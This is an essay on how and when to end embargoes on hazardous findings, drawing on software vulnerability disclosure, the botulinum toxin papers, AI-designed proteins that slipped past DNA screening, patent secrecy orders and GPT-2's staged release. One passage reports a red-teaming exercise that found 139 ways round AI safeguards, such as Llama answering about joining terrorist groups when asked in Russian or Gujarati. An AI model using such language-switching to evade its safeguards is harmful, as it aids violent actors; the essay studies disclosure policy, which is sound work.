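Naming a product could draw attackers to it, which is the attention hazard Bostrom described. Willis expects little harm, because the announcements contain no technical details and everyone already assumes complex software has flaws. This reasoning is convincing for Windows, which is so large that knowing it has a flaw barely narrows an attacker's search, but less so for a small program.

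### What a deadline does to a vendor

A vendor that delays a patch saves its engineers' time, while its users bear most of the risk of an attack. A deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, because if it hasn't released a patch by then, the public will learn that it left its users exposed.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Since February 2015, when Project Zero introduced the 14-day extension, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60, about 3 per cent, without a patch.

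These are Project Zero's own figures, and they include no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Vendors may have been getting faster anyway. But the team also reports that one vendor became 40 per cent faster over seven years at responding to flaws in the same product, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates because of the policy. Together with the model by Arora and colleagues, in which a shorter protected period makes a vendor patch sooner, this is fairly good evidence that deadlines work.

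The threat to publish has to be credible. Project Zero had made only 10 exceptions to its deadline in 2,103 cases, including a 216-day wait for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors. If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, the team immediately publishes the details and its assessment of the vendor's response, so a vendor can't gain time by dismissing a report.

Project Zero argues that it can safely carry out its threat because publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers. A typical report describes one link in the chain of flaws an attacker would need, and turning it into a working attack takes substantial effort. Anyone able to do that could usually find another way in. A laboratory considering a similar deadline for a dangerous AI finding would first have to ask whether publishing the finding would do as little harm.

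### OpenAI's open-ended policy

OpenAI chose not to set a fixed disclosure deadline for the flaws that its staff and AI systems find in other companies' software. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI expects its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix properly.

Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company usually publishes a security flaw only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted with appropriate diligence, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public.

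This policy suits a volunteer project that is trying hard to fix a difficult flaw, but with a slow company it partly recreates the problem that led Google's researchers to adopt deadlines. Because OpenAI decides what counts as appropriate diligence, a vendor can't know when its time will run out and may reasonably guess that OpenAI will be patient. Vendors still have less control than they had under Google's old practice, because OpenAI keeps the right to publish.

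Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in 2026, when it cut its deadline for serious flaws in other people's software to 30 days.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

A slow patch does more harm if attackers are likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Two 2017 studies tried to measure how often this happens and got very different results.

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public patch. A private group of researchers gave them data from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 exploits, the programs that take advantage of such flaws. The flaws became public an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months before someone patched them or an upgrade made them useless (The Intercept, 2017), and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

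Those figures imply that a flaw's chance of reaching the end of its life was about 17 per cent a year during the first 18 months and about 13 per cent a year over the next eight years. This fits the earlier suggestion that a secret becomes somewhat safer once it has survived its first months. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw, such as its type or the system it affected, that reliably predicted how long it would last, although they may have had too few cases to detect one.

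They also estimated how much of a stockpile of secret flaws outsiders would find and disclose. The median was 5.76 per cent over a year and 0.87 per cent over 90 days. The yearly figure is lower than the flaws' lifespans suggest, perhaps because an upgrade can remove a flaw that no one else has found.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead examined reports to vendors, using 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7 per cent of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was lowest for OpenSSL, at 3.5 per cent, and highest for Android, at 21.9 per cent, with Chrome at 10.8 per cent. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the original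 report.

(An earlier version of the study gave a range of 15 to 20 per cent, which Naked Security and others reported. Herr and colleagues lowered their estimates after discovering that many of the duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.)

Within three months, another party had reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android ones. These rates are 11 and 23 times the RAND figure for 90 days. Most of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that a skilled private group had chosen for their usefulness in attacks. That group may have searched by hand for flaws that automatic tools miss. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw, and many of those parties were searching the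 same popular programs with similar tools.

The RAND sample was also small, with usable dates for only about 127 flaws, and the underlying data are secret. The data that Herr and colleagues used may instead overstate how often people independently find the same flaw, because when a well-known researcher publishes several flaws in one program, others start looking there.

However, vendors' records miss many rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw once it is public, and criminals don't report flaws at all. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for years. In 2014, Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta.

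Neither study measured how often two secret stockpiles overlap. Intelligence agencies would most want to know this rate, and such overlap is the closest parallel to two AI laboratories keeping the same finding private.

The choice of estimate can change the decision. If rediscovery continued at the pace of the first three months, half of the Android flaws would have a second finder within about 9 months and half of the Chrome flaws within about 21 months. For the RAND stockpile, the one-year rate implies that this would take nearly 12 years. In the earlier example of a growing hazard, withholding was worthwhile only if this half-life was more than 8 months, or more than 12 months if the second finder kept quiet. With the 12-month threshold, withholding would be worthwhile at the Chrome or RAND rate but not at the Android rate.

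### What AI changes

All of those figures come from before AI systems could find and exploit flaws well. Even then, skilled people in the RAND data took a median of 22 days to go from finding a usable flaw to having a working exploit, and almost a third of the exploits took a week or less.

Releasing a patch starts a similar race between attackers building an exploit and users installing the patch. Project Zero says attackers study patches to work out what the vendor fixed, and quickly learn the full details even if everyone tries to withhold them. Landolt and colleagues assumed in their model that users take about nine weeks to install a patch. If an attacker needs 22 days to build an exploit, the exploit will work on a typical user's computer for about six weeks. If AI cuts the 22 days to one, it will work for almost nine weeks. Keeping the technical details secret for 30 days after the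 patch does little to stop an attacker who can build an exploit from the patch that fast, so quicker installation becomes much more important.

AI also makes it easier to find flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview. This kind of embargo restricts access to the means of finding flaws instead of keeping each flaw secret. A single restriction can protect against thousands of flaws that nobody has found yet, but it stops working when attackers get a comparable model from someone else.

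If open models trailed Mythos Preview by almost seven months, the lag AISI measured on its simulated network attack, the selected firms' head start would be a little longer than the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated. Another company could match Mythos Preview sooner without releasing its own model's weights, but attackers would then have to get past that company's safeguards.

Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they can also fix them faster. Suppose a software project can fix 10 flaws a month, and AI tools raise the number of valid reports from 8 a month to 30. After six weeks, the project has received 45 reports and fixed 15, so it has a backlog of 30 flaws, or three months of work. If it fixes flaws in the order they were reported, every later flaw will miss a 90-day deadline. If it fixes the most serious flaws first, the rest will become public without a patch.

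A deadline can make a vendor work harder or hire more engineers, but it can't do much for a volunteer project that is already at its limit. Project Zero reported fewer than 200 flaws a year, spread across many vendors, so its record doesn't cover this situation. OpenAI expects AI to write reliable patches too, which would help, but someone would still have to test and distribute them.

### Is 90 days too long or too short?

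A 90-day deadline can be too long for a flaw that AI makes easy to find. The table shows what would happen if AI multiplied the historical rediscovery rates by five, which is an invented figure.

| Source of the data | Found again within about 90 days | At five times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's private stockpile | 0.9% | 4% |
| Chrome | 9.5% | 39% |
| Android | 20.2% | 68% |

Cutting the deadline to 30 days would leave much of the risk in place. At five times the historical rate, someone else would still find about 53 per cent of the Android flaws within the first month. A shorter deadline helps mainly when it makes the vendor finish the fix sooner, because otherwise it only exposes the flaw earlier.

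For other products, 90 days is too short. A separate RAND report, on the cost of maintaining cyber weapons, found that mobile phones received minor updates every 20 days on average, while industrial control systems received them every 178 days. A phone could receive several updates before the deadline, but the maker of a control system might have a patch ready on day 90 and still not deliver it for months.

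The same deadline can therefore be too long for one product and too short for another. It can even be both for one flaw, if attackers are likely to find it within weeks and users can't install a fix for half a year. No publication date solves that problem, so the vendor has to protect users in some other way, such as by turning off the vulnerable feature until the patch arrives.

### When nobody can issue a patch

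AI researchers borrowed many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security. When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in 2019, one of the students who reproduced it told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delayed publication by only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted the comparison was sound and described what determines whether publishing a finding helps attackers more than defenders.

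How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge or learned it from one another anyway, and on whether they can use it. To do any harm, they have to notice and understand the research, and they may also need a lot of money or further expertise. Even defensive research can help them, since the design of a detector may show them how to avoid detection.

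Defenders may also know about the danger already, or be able to discover it themselves. If not, publication could get more people working on a solution. This helps only if a good solution exists, which is less likely when the weakness is basic to the system, attacks are hard to detect, or an attack is powerful enough to overwhelm any defence. The solution must also reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can protect all its users with one change, but owners of physical locks have to replace them one by one.

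Software flaws do well on most of these tests. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives less protection.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with research on enriching uranium. A centrifuge design could help a country make a bomb, but it wouldn't help a neighbouring country build better shelters. Some biological research has a similar problem, because scientists have struggled to develop vaccines against certain viruses, such as HIV.

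Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be hard to fix too, and that detecting it would not be enough. The creators of Grover, a model that generates false news articles, also built a detector for them. When they filtered Grover's output with it, the articles that got through were harder to detect. A system that recognises cloned voices might work well in a laboratory, but using it to prevent fraud could mean monitoring everyone's phone calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make people less secure in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their analysis left out the wider benefits of science, so it isn't a complete case for secrecy.

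Later events suggest that the ability to deliver a fix matters most, and that the field of research is a poor guide to whether anyone can. Microsoft's work on dangerous proteins concerned biology, but DNA companies could patch their screening software. The ten months of private work was, however, much longer than Project Zero would have allowed. Among AI models, developers can repair only the ones they host.

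Software flaws may also have become less like the favourable case Shevlane and Dafoe described. Project Zero's argument that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers depends on how much work it takes to turn a report into an attack. An AI model that does most of that work lets less skilled people attack using a published report. The same model could also let them find flaws without a report, in which case publication would help them less. If AI is much better at exploiting known flaws than at finding new ones, publishing before a patch is ready will become more dangerous than it was when Project Zero designed its policy.

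A deadline loses most of its purpose when nobody can issue a patch. If researchers promised that in 90 days they would publish a method for making a new poison, no vendor would work faster because of it, and the deadline would only set the date when more people could make the poison. The researchers might hope the deadline would press a government to act, but governments are slow. The new American rules on DNA orders, for example, allow 340 days before they take effect. The researchers could warn officials and the public without setting a date for publishing the method.

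## Should an embargo end on a date or on a condition?

A fixed end date is easy to check and hard to extend unnoticed, but it may arrive before any defence exists. A publication deadline can also push a software company to fix a flaw sooner, but for many AI findings there is no company that could supply a fix. A condition is tied more closely to the hazard, but it may never be met, and the person who judges whether it has been met may have reasons to prefer secrecy.

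Suppose a finding will be safe to publish once a defence is in use, and there is an 80 per cent chance that anyone ever builds one. If someone does, it takes 12 months on average, with the same chance of success in each month until it is finished. A laboratory that sets its publication date at 12 months will publish without a defence about half the time. When the defence does come first, the finding stays secret for an average of seven months longer than necessary. Moving the date to 24 months cuts the chance of publishing without a defence to 31 per cent but raises the average unnecessary wait to nearly 16 months. An embargo that ends when the defence is in use avoids both errors but has a 20 per cent chance of never ending.

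### Which conditions are usable?

The most obvious condition is that a defence is in use. Computer scientists were discussing this by 2018, when Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* described holding back harmful results until an effective countermeasure was ready. The organisations that install the defence can confirm that it is in use, or a coordinator can count how many have installed it. If the condition is vague, someone who wants to publish early can treat the release of a patch as if everyone had installed it, and someone who prefers secrecy can keep raising the standard for "effective". The condition should therefore specify the defence, who needs it and how well it has to work.

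For a training insight, the natural condition for ending an embargo is that a named rival has caught up. An outside tester can compare the two laboratories' models, but usually can't see whether the rival has the same method. The laboratory can prolong the embargo by choosing a benchmark on which the rival still looks weak. A rival that has quietly caught up may help it do so, because continued secrecy keeps the method from everyone behind them both.

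Independent publication is easier to verify, since anyone can read the other paper. Disputes will usually be about whether it contains the same finding. A laboratory can always point to some detail that the other paper lacks, and that may be a fair objection if the method depends on it. An expert who has read both versions in confidence could settle the dispute. The laboratory should then release only what has become public, because its own version might include steps that the other paper omits.

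A cost threshold has to specify which cost it covers. Secrecy protects less as a finding becomes cheaper to recreate independently, but more as it becomes cheaper to use. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Axios that one reason to suppress a finding would be that it is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Analysts can check the price of chips or DNA, but a laboratory can still choose which expenses to count, for example by leaving out earlier research.

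### The botulinum toxin papers

In October 2013, Jason Barash, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years, which they had found in a sample from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and they believed no existing antitoxin could neutralise the new type. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on it without the gene sequence, which might have helped someone make the toxin. Scientific American's *Botulism Bioterror Worries Keep Research under Wraps* reports that the journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

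Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu paper had caused a similar dispute, asked why the researchers hadn't waited for the antitoxin and then published everything. David Hooper, one of the journal's editors, answered that the discovery was too important to keep from other scientists. One of the journal's reviewers had also advised waiting a year or two, until there were countermeasures. The reviewer thought that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but that the papers had little value for medicine or biodefence without it.

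Other laboratories needed the microbe, which Arnon had, to find out whether existing antitoxins worked. GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes how hard the strain was to get. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, first asked for it in 2011. Officials from several agencies asked again at a meeting in May 2012. That September, an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon that he would "simply declare defeat" if the talks remained unproductive. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

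Arnon also refused to give the sequence to other botulism researchers. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School said even part of it would have improved diagnostic tests, which couldn't otherwise identify patients poisoned by the new toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin objected that nobody outside Arnon's laboratory could judge whether the toxin was new. The journal's editors said they had expected Arnon to share his strain and data with reputable scientists.

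The embargo had no outside judge either. An editorial in the journal gave the impression that government agencies had approved the plan to withhold the sequence until countermeasures existed. George Korch of the Department of Health and Human Services denied this in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014), writing that the government had not reviewed the manuscripts, recommended withholding the sequence or set any conditions. Arnon also told the editors that the government had not recommended withholding it.

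Once the CDC had the strain, it found that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile worked. GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) explains that the toxin was a natural hybrid of two known ones, and that the part the immune system recognises was very similar to type A. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that Arnon's team had used an older military antitoxin, and guessed that their results differed because it was weaker.

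The sequence became public on 11 December 2014, after a 14-month embargo, when Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues described the strain's genome in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (2014) and put it in a public database. Most of them worked for the Food and Drug Administration, and Rummel was a co-author. They had resequenced the strain themselves and consulted the CDC, which already had preliminary evidence that the antitoxin worked.

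Researchers still disagreed about whether the embargo's condition had been met. In *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2016), the discoverers and other researchers reported that existing antitoxins neutralised the toxin only at a ratio of at least 1,190 to 1, which they saw as a reason to develop stronger ones. According to the review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, existing antitoxins work, but are 20 to more than 500 times less efficient than against standard toxins. Nobody had said in 2013 how effective an antitoxin would have to be to meet the condition. Dover, Barash and colleagues (2021) published the California team's own complete genome in *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh*, more than six years after the government scientists had released theirs.

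Arnon may well have acted in good faith. Leonard Smith, an army researcher and friend of his, told NPR that Arnon didn't want anyone to accuse him of releasing information that could harm the United States. But that fear gave him a personal interest in secrecy, even without rivalry or a commercial motive.

Paul Keim, a former chair of the American biosecurity advisory board, praised the journal for publishing the warning without the sequence. But he thought other laboratories should have received both the strain and the sequence sooner, under confidential agreements. He suggested giving such data to a third party with no conflict of interest, or adding a sunset clause that would eventually require their release.

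A two-year sunset clause on publication would have made no difference here, because the sequence came out sooner. An early deadline for giving the strain to the CDC would have helped. The agency needed less than a year to show that the antitoxin worked, so if it had received the strain when it first asked, it might have shown this before the papers appeared. When the end of an embargo depends on a test, the laboratory should set a date for giving the testers what they need, even if it sets none for publication.

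### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Microsoft's project on AI-designed proteins gave defenders the material much sooner. The Tech (2025) reports that the researchers sent altered versions of ricin to four DNA-synthesis companies, and virtually all of the versions passed the screening. In October 2023, the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council advised the team against distributing its first paper on the problem. The team instead shared it with a few companies and officials and waited to go public until companies had widely adopted the patches.

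The companies had good reason to cooperate, since the weakness was in their own screening. They could also reach one another through a consortium of more than 40 companies and organisations in 10 countries, chaired by James Diggans of Twist Bioscience. The consortium makes it much easier to find out who has installed a patch, although it doesn't cover suppliers that never joined.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025) appeared in *Science* two years after the discovery it reports. But the general finding seems to have been secret for about 14 months, because Microsoft Research lists a December 2024 preprint on the process, results and recommendations.

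Microsoft describes the patched systems as "significantly more AI-resilient". In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer and the project's leader, says he still expects a continuing need to find and fix new weaknesses. A laboratory that copies this condition should decide in advance what share of dangerous sequences the patched tools must catch and how many suppliers must use them. Otherwise, researchers who want to publish could settle for less than they would have demanded at the start.

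The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) still restricts the most sensitive data and code. The condition for releasing them is vaguer, because Microsoft's account includes no test for deciding when the risks have fallen far enough. Approved researchers sign agreements written for their case that forbid them to disclose the material. Another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue. IBBIS has no product to protect, but it isn't completely independent of the study, because its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the paper.

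### Secrecy orders and declassification

If officials are free to renew a time limit, it can last for as long as a condition holds, as it does in American patent law. If the head of a government agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. According to the Federal Register (2025), the order blocks both publication and the patent for as long as national security requires. Each order lasts a year, and the government can renew it a year at a time, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Comments on Updating Patent Secrecy and Export License Forms*.

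Secrecy orders on inventions come up for renewal each year, but the government renews most of them year after year, as Aftergood (2017) observed in *Invention Secrecy Activity Rises Slightly*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in force in September 2024. Over the previous five years, the government had imposed 674 new orders and rescinded 81, an average of about 0.27 per cent of existing orders a year. At that rate, about half of today's orders would still be in force after 250 years.

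Some of those inventions may deserve such long secrecy. Most seem to have military uses, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders can't judge. Whether or not the secrecy is deserved, the agency that wanted the order has little reason to let it lapse, because most of the loss from renewal falls on the inventor, who goes another year without publication or patent rights.

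The end of the Second World War released far more inventions from secrecy than yearly renewal does now. After the war ended in 1945, the government lifted more than 6,500 secrecy orders and kept several hundred, according to *Invention Secrecy Act*, an encyclopedia article. Peace removed the reason for most of the orders at once, and everyone could see that the war was over. But the Cold War brought the number back up to nearly 2,400 by 1951.

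The United States uses both dates and conditions to end the secrecy of classified documents. The official who classifies a document can name a date or event for its declassification, but Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set a maximum of 25 years for most records of historical value. Agencies can exempt records whose release could damage national security, including those that would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction. Declassified records do not become public immediately because the National Archives must first process them, according to the National Security Archive.

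AI laboratories could borrow this structure by releasing ordinary training insights automatically and exempting findings that would still help someone cause serious harm. They would need to define the exemption narrowly and have someone outside the laboratory apply it, or exemptions could become as routine as renewals of secrecy orders.

### A test report with no release date

Some embargoes have neither a date nor a condition. In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Their targets included Meta's Llama and a tool that makes video avatars. The exercise, part of a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programme, also tested whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful to testers. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the researchers found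 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati.

NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, and most of the sources for the political explanation were anonymous.

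In September 2025, one participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report had not come out. A month later, the organisers described the exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They explain how they chose the testers and set the tasks, but they don't list the weaknesses, and they refer to NIST only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". No full version of the report appears to have come out since.

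Some of the 139 methods in this report might have helped attackers, which could have been a good reason to delay parts of it. That delay could have ended once the companies, whose representatives attended the exercise, had fixed their systems. It wouldn't have covered the researchers' complaint that some of NIST's risk categories were too vague to use, because publishing that wouldn't have helped attackers. If officials withheld the report to avoid a political dispute, no technical change would end the embargo. A publication date agreed before the exercise might not have bound the new administration, but officials would have had to break it openly.

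### Combining dates and conditions

The simplest hybrid sets a condition and a latest date, and the laboratory publishes at whichever comes first. For the defence in the first example, a 36-month limit would arrive before the condition was met about 24 per cent of the time, mostly because nobody would ever build the defence.

What happens on the latest date should depend on the hazard. If the finding is a training insight, the laboratory can publish it, as Google DeepMind could after its reported six-month embargo. If the danger has been growing and there is still no defence, automatic publication would release the finding at a very bad time. In that case, the decision should pass to someone with no stake in the result, so that the laboratory still can't extend the embargo on its own.

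Under a second hybrid, the finding becomes public on a set date unless someone justifies renewing the embargo. Secrecy orders suggest that a right to renew isn't enough of a check. Whoever asks for more time should have to say what they expect to change before the next date. If they gave the same reason last time and nothing changed, they should need better evidence. The laboratory should also publish how many embargoes it has renewed and how many it has let expire. The Patent Office's figures show how rarely secrecy orders end, and they disclose nothing about the inventions.

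With a scheduled review, by contrast, secrecy continues unless the reviewers decide to end it. This suits a finding that is likely to stay dangerous for many years, but each review is another chance to publish by mistake. If reviewers wrongly release a dangerous finding 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that they will release it within ten yearly reviews. Reviewers should therefore see the reasons for earlier decisions and ask what has changed, instead of judging the finding afresh each year. They should also meet early after an important event, such as a leak or the release of a much more capable open model.

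Finding qualified reviewers may be the hardest part of ending an embargo on a condition. Arturo Casadevall, a journal editor who served on the biosecurity advisory board, told NPR in 2014 that journals were deciding how to handle risky papers case by case, without enough expertise. He and several other editors wanted a national board to assess such papers. A board could also judge whether an embargo's condition had been met, but it would need access to the withheld material.

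The table matches each design to a hazard that shrinks, one that grows, and one that stays serious until a defence is in use.

| Design | Shrinking hazard | Growing hazard | Defence-limited hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Works well if the date reflects how fast the insight loses value | Poor, since publication may come when the danger is greatest | Risky, unless the deadline makes someone build the defence sooner |
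| Condition alone | Works with parity or independent publication, but the laboratory may stretch it | May never end, which can be right if someone independent judges it | Follows the defence closely, but lasts forever if none arrives |
| Condition with a latest date | Best choice when the laboratory can observe parity | Use the date to transfer the decision, not to publish | Best choice, with an early deadline for giving defenders the material |
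| Date with justified renewal | Useful if rivals are slower than expected | Works only if an independent judge can keep renewing | Useful when a defence is close but late |
| Scheduled review | Usually more trouble than the insight is worth | Best choice, with a high standard for release | Useful when no defence is in prospect |

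## What can be released in stages, and what does staging achieve?

A laboratory can end an embargo in stages. It can first disclose that it has a result, then explain why the result matters, describe the general approach, publish the full method, and finally release the artefacts, such as code, data or model weights. Each step usually gives outsiders more practical help than the one before. But a skilled rival may need only a hint, while most people who want to do harm need the full method or the artefacts.

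### What a hint gives a rival

An invented example shows how much a hint can be worth. A rival can think of ten ways to halve its training costs, and testing each one takes a month and $1 million. It puts the chance that any of them works at only 20 per cent, and success would be worth $15 million. The expected gain is $3 million, while the expected cost is about $9 million if the rival stops at the first success, so it doesn't run the tests.

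Then a laboratory announces that it has halved its costs, and the rival concludes that one of the ten must work. Searching now costs the rival $5.5 million on average, and it is certain to gain $15 million. It starts work and finds the method in about five and a half months. If the laboratory also describes the general approach, the rival needs only one month. Publishing the full method would save the rival at most that remaining month.

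The rival's decision to search also depends on how significant it thinks the result is. If it knew that a method existed but thought the method was worth only $4 million, it still wouldn't search.

The early stages of a release can erase much of the lead from a training insight. A laboratory that announces a breakthrough to impress investors and then holds back the paper for a year may get less than half the lead time it expects, because the announcement gives rivals a hint. A product can give the same hint without any announcement, as o1 did. The hint helps a rival much less if none of its own ideas is right, or if the method is a collection of hundreds of small adjustments.

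### What a hint gives someone who wants to do harm

Most people who might misuse a finding can't work out the missing steps, even when they know that someone else has. In another invented example, ten people try to cause a certain harm, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding without help, so the expected number of successes is 0.01. News coverage of a dangerous result attracts another 90 people, which raises the expected number to 0.1. If the laboratory then publishes the full method and each person's chance rises to one in 20, the expected number becomes 5.

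Publicity made the danger ten times worse, but withholding the method still prevents 98 per cent of the expected harm. It can therefore be reasonable to publish only a warning without operational detail, like the one about AI-designed toxic molecules.

A partial release that is safe today may not stay safe. Suppose a laboratory's announcement attracts 100 people who try to work out the steps it withheld. If better AI tools later raise each person's chance of success to one in 100, on average one of them will succeed, and the laboratory can't take back the announcement. A laboratory planning a partial release should therefore consider how hard the missing steps are to work out now and how hard they will be in five years.

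### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and released it in four sizes over almost nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes, and some of the training data |
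| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release so far, and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A system for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The November date comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).)

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model, the training data and the training code because people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and wasn't sure it was right. OpenAI knew some researchers could reproduce the work, but thought withholding it would limit how many could do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

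OpenAI released only GPT-2's artefacts in stages. On the first day, it disclosed that the model existed, showed what it could do and published a paper on the approach, which was to scale up its earlier GPT model to more than ten times as many parameters and train it on more than ten times as much data. This gave other groups most of the information they needed to start.

### The replications

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to reproduce the full model that spring. He had never used this type of model, and in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800. Google supplied most of the computing power for free. He had already released a model slightly larger than OpenAI's biggest public version, and he planned to release the full-size one on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

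Leahy dropped his plan six days after explaining it. OpenAI staff had spent an hour talking to him without changing his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online post that quotes his explanation, reports that a later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him. Leahy still stood by most of his arguments about GPT-2, but he now thought researchers needed a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous.

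His copy was also worse than the smallest model OpenAI had released, perhaps partly because Leahy had been unable to find out some of OpenAI's training settings. One commenter called his restraint purely symbolic. In his *Addendum*, however, he pointed out that someone could start from his weak model and save a good deal of computing power in training a stronger one. Releasing something that does little harm itself can therefore still make it easier to build something more harmful.

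Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, went further and released their version of OpenAI's model. They had no experience with language models, and they adapted the code of Grover, the generator of false news articles. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, though the same job now costs less than $100. The students' model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they tried.

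On 29 August 2019, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* mentioned Cohen's open version, so the public had a comparable model about six months after the announcement, while OpenAI's schedule ran for almost nine. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it kept to its plan to give researchers an example of a complete staged release. The last two months were useful as a demonstration but could not have prevented much misuse.

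The delay lasted six months, which is longer than one might expect given how many groups could have ended it. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size version by then. Some developers of similar models were also cautious. Grover's creators initially kept their largest versions private, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that was as small as those already public. Two students were able to end the delay on their own, so it lasted as long as it did partly because others chose to go along with it.

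### What OpenAI learned from each stage

Releasing only the small model in February mainly gave people more time before the full model came out. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose as time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. But people who experimented with a model a twelfth of the size could learn little about how someone would misuse the full one.

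The May release dealt with part of this problem. OpenAI published about 250,000 text samples for each combination of model and settings it used. Researchers could study the full model's writing and try to build detectors without being able to run the model. They couldn't learn from fixed samples what happens when someone adapts the model to a new purpose, so OpenAI shared the larger models with selected partners.

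By August, researchers at Cornell University, one of those partners, had found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said results like these made it more cautious in general, but it still released the 774-million-parameter model.

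In November, a second Cornell survey supported releasing the full model. Readers scored the credibility of the text out of 10, and the average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the full model. Because the last increase was only 0.19, OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model. This is the best evidence that staging helped with a decision, because the comparison shows how much credibility each larger model would add. But the survey measured how convincing an article seemed to a reader, and people had also feared spam and abuse, where volume may matter more than quality.

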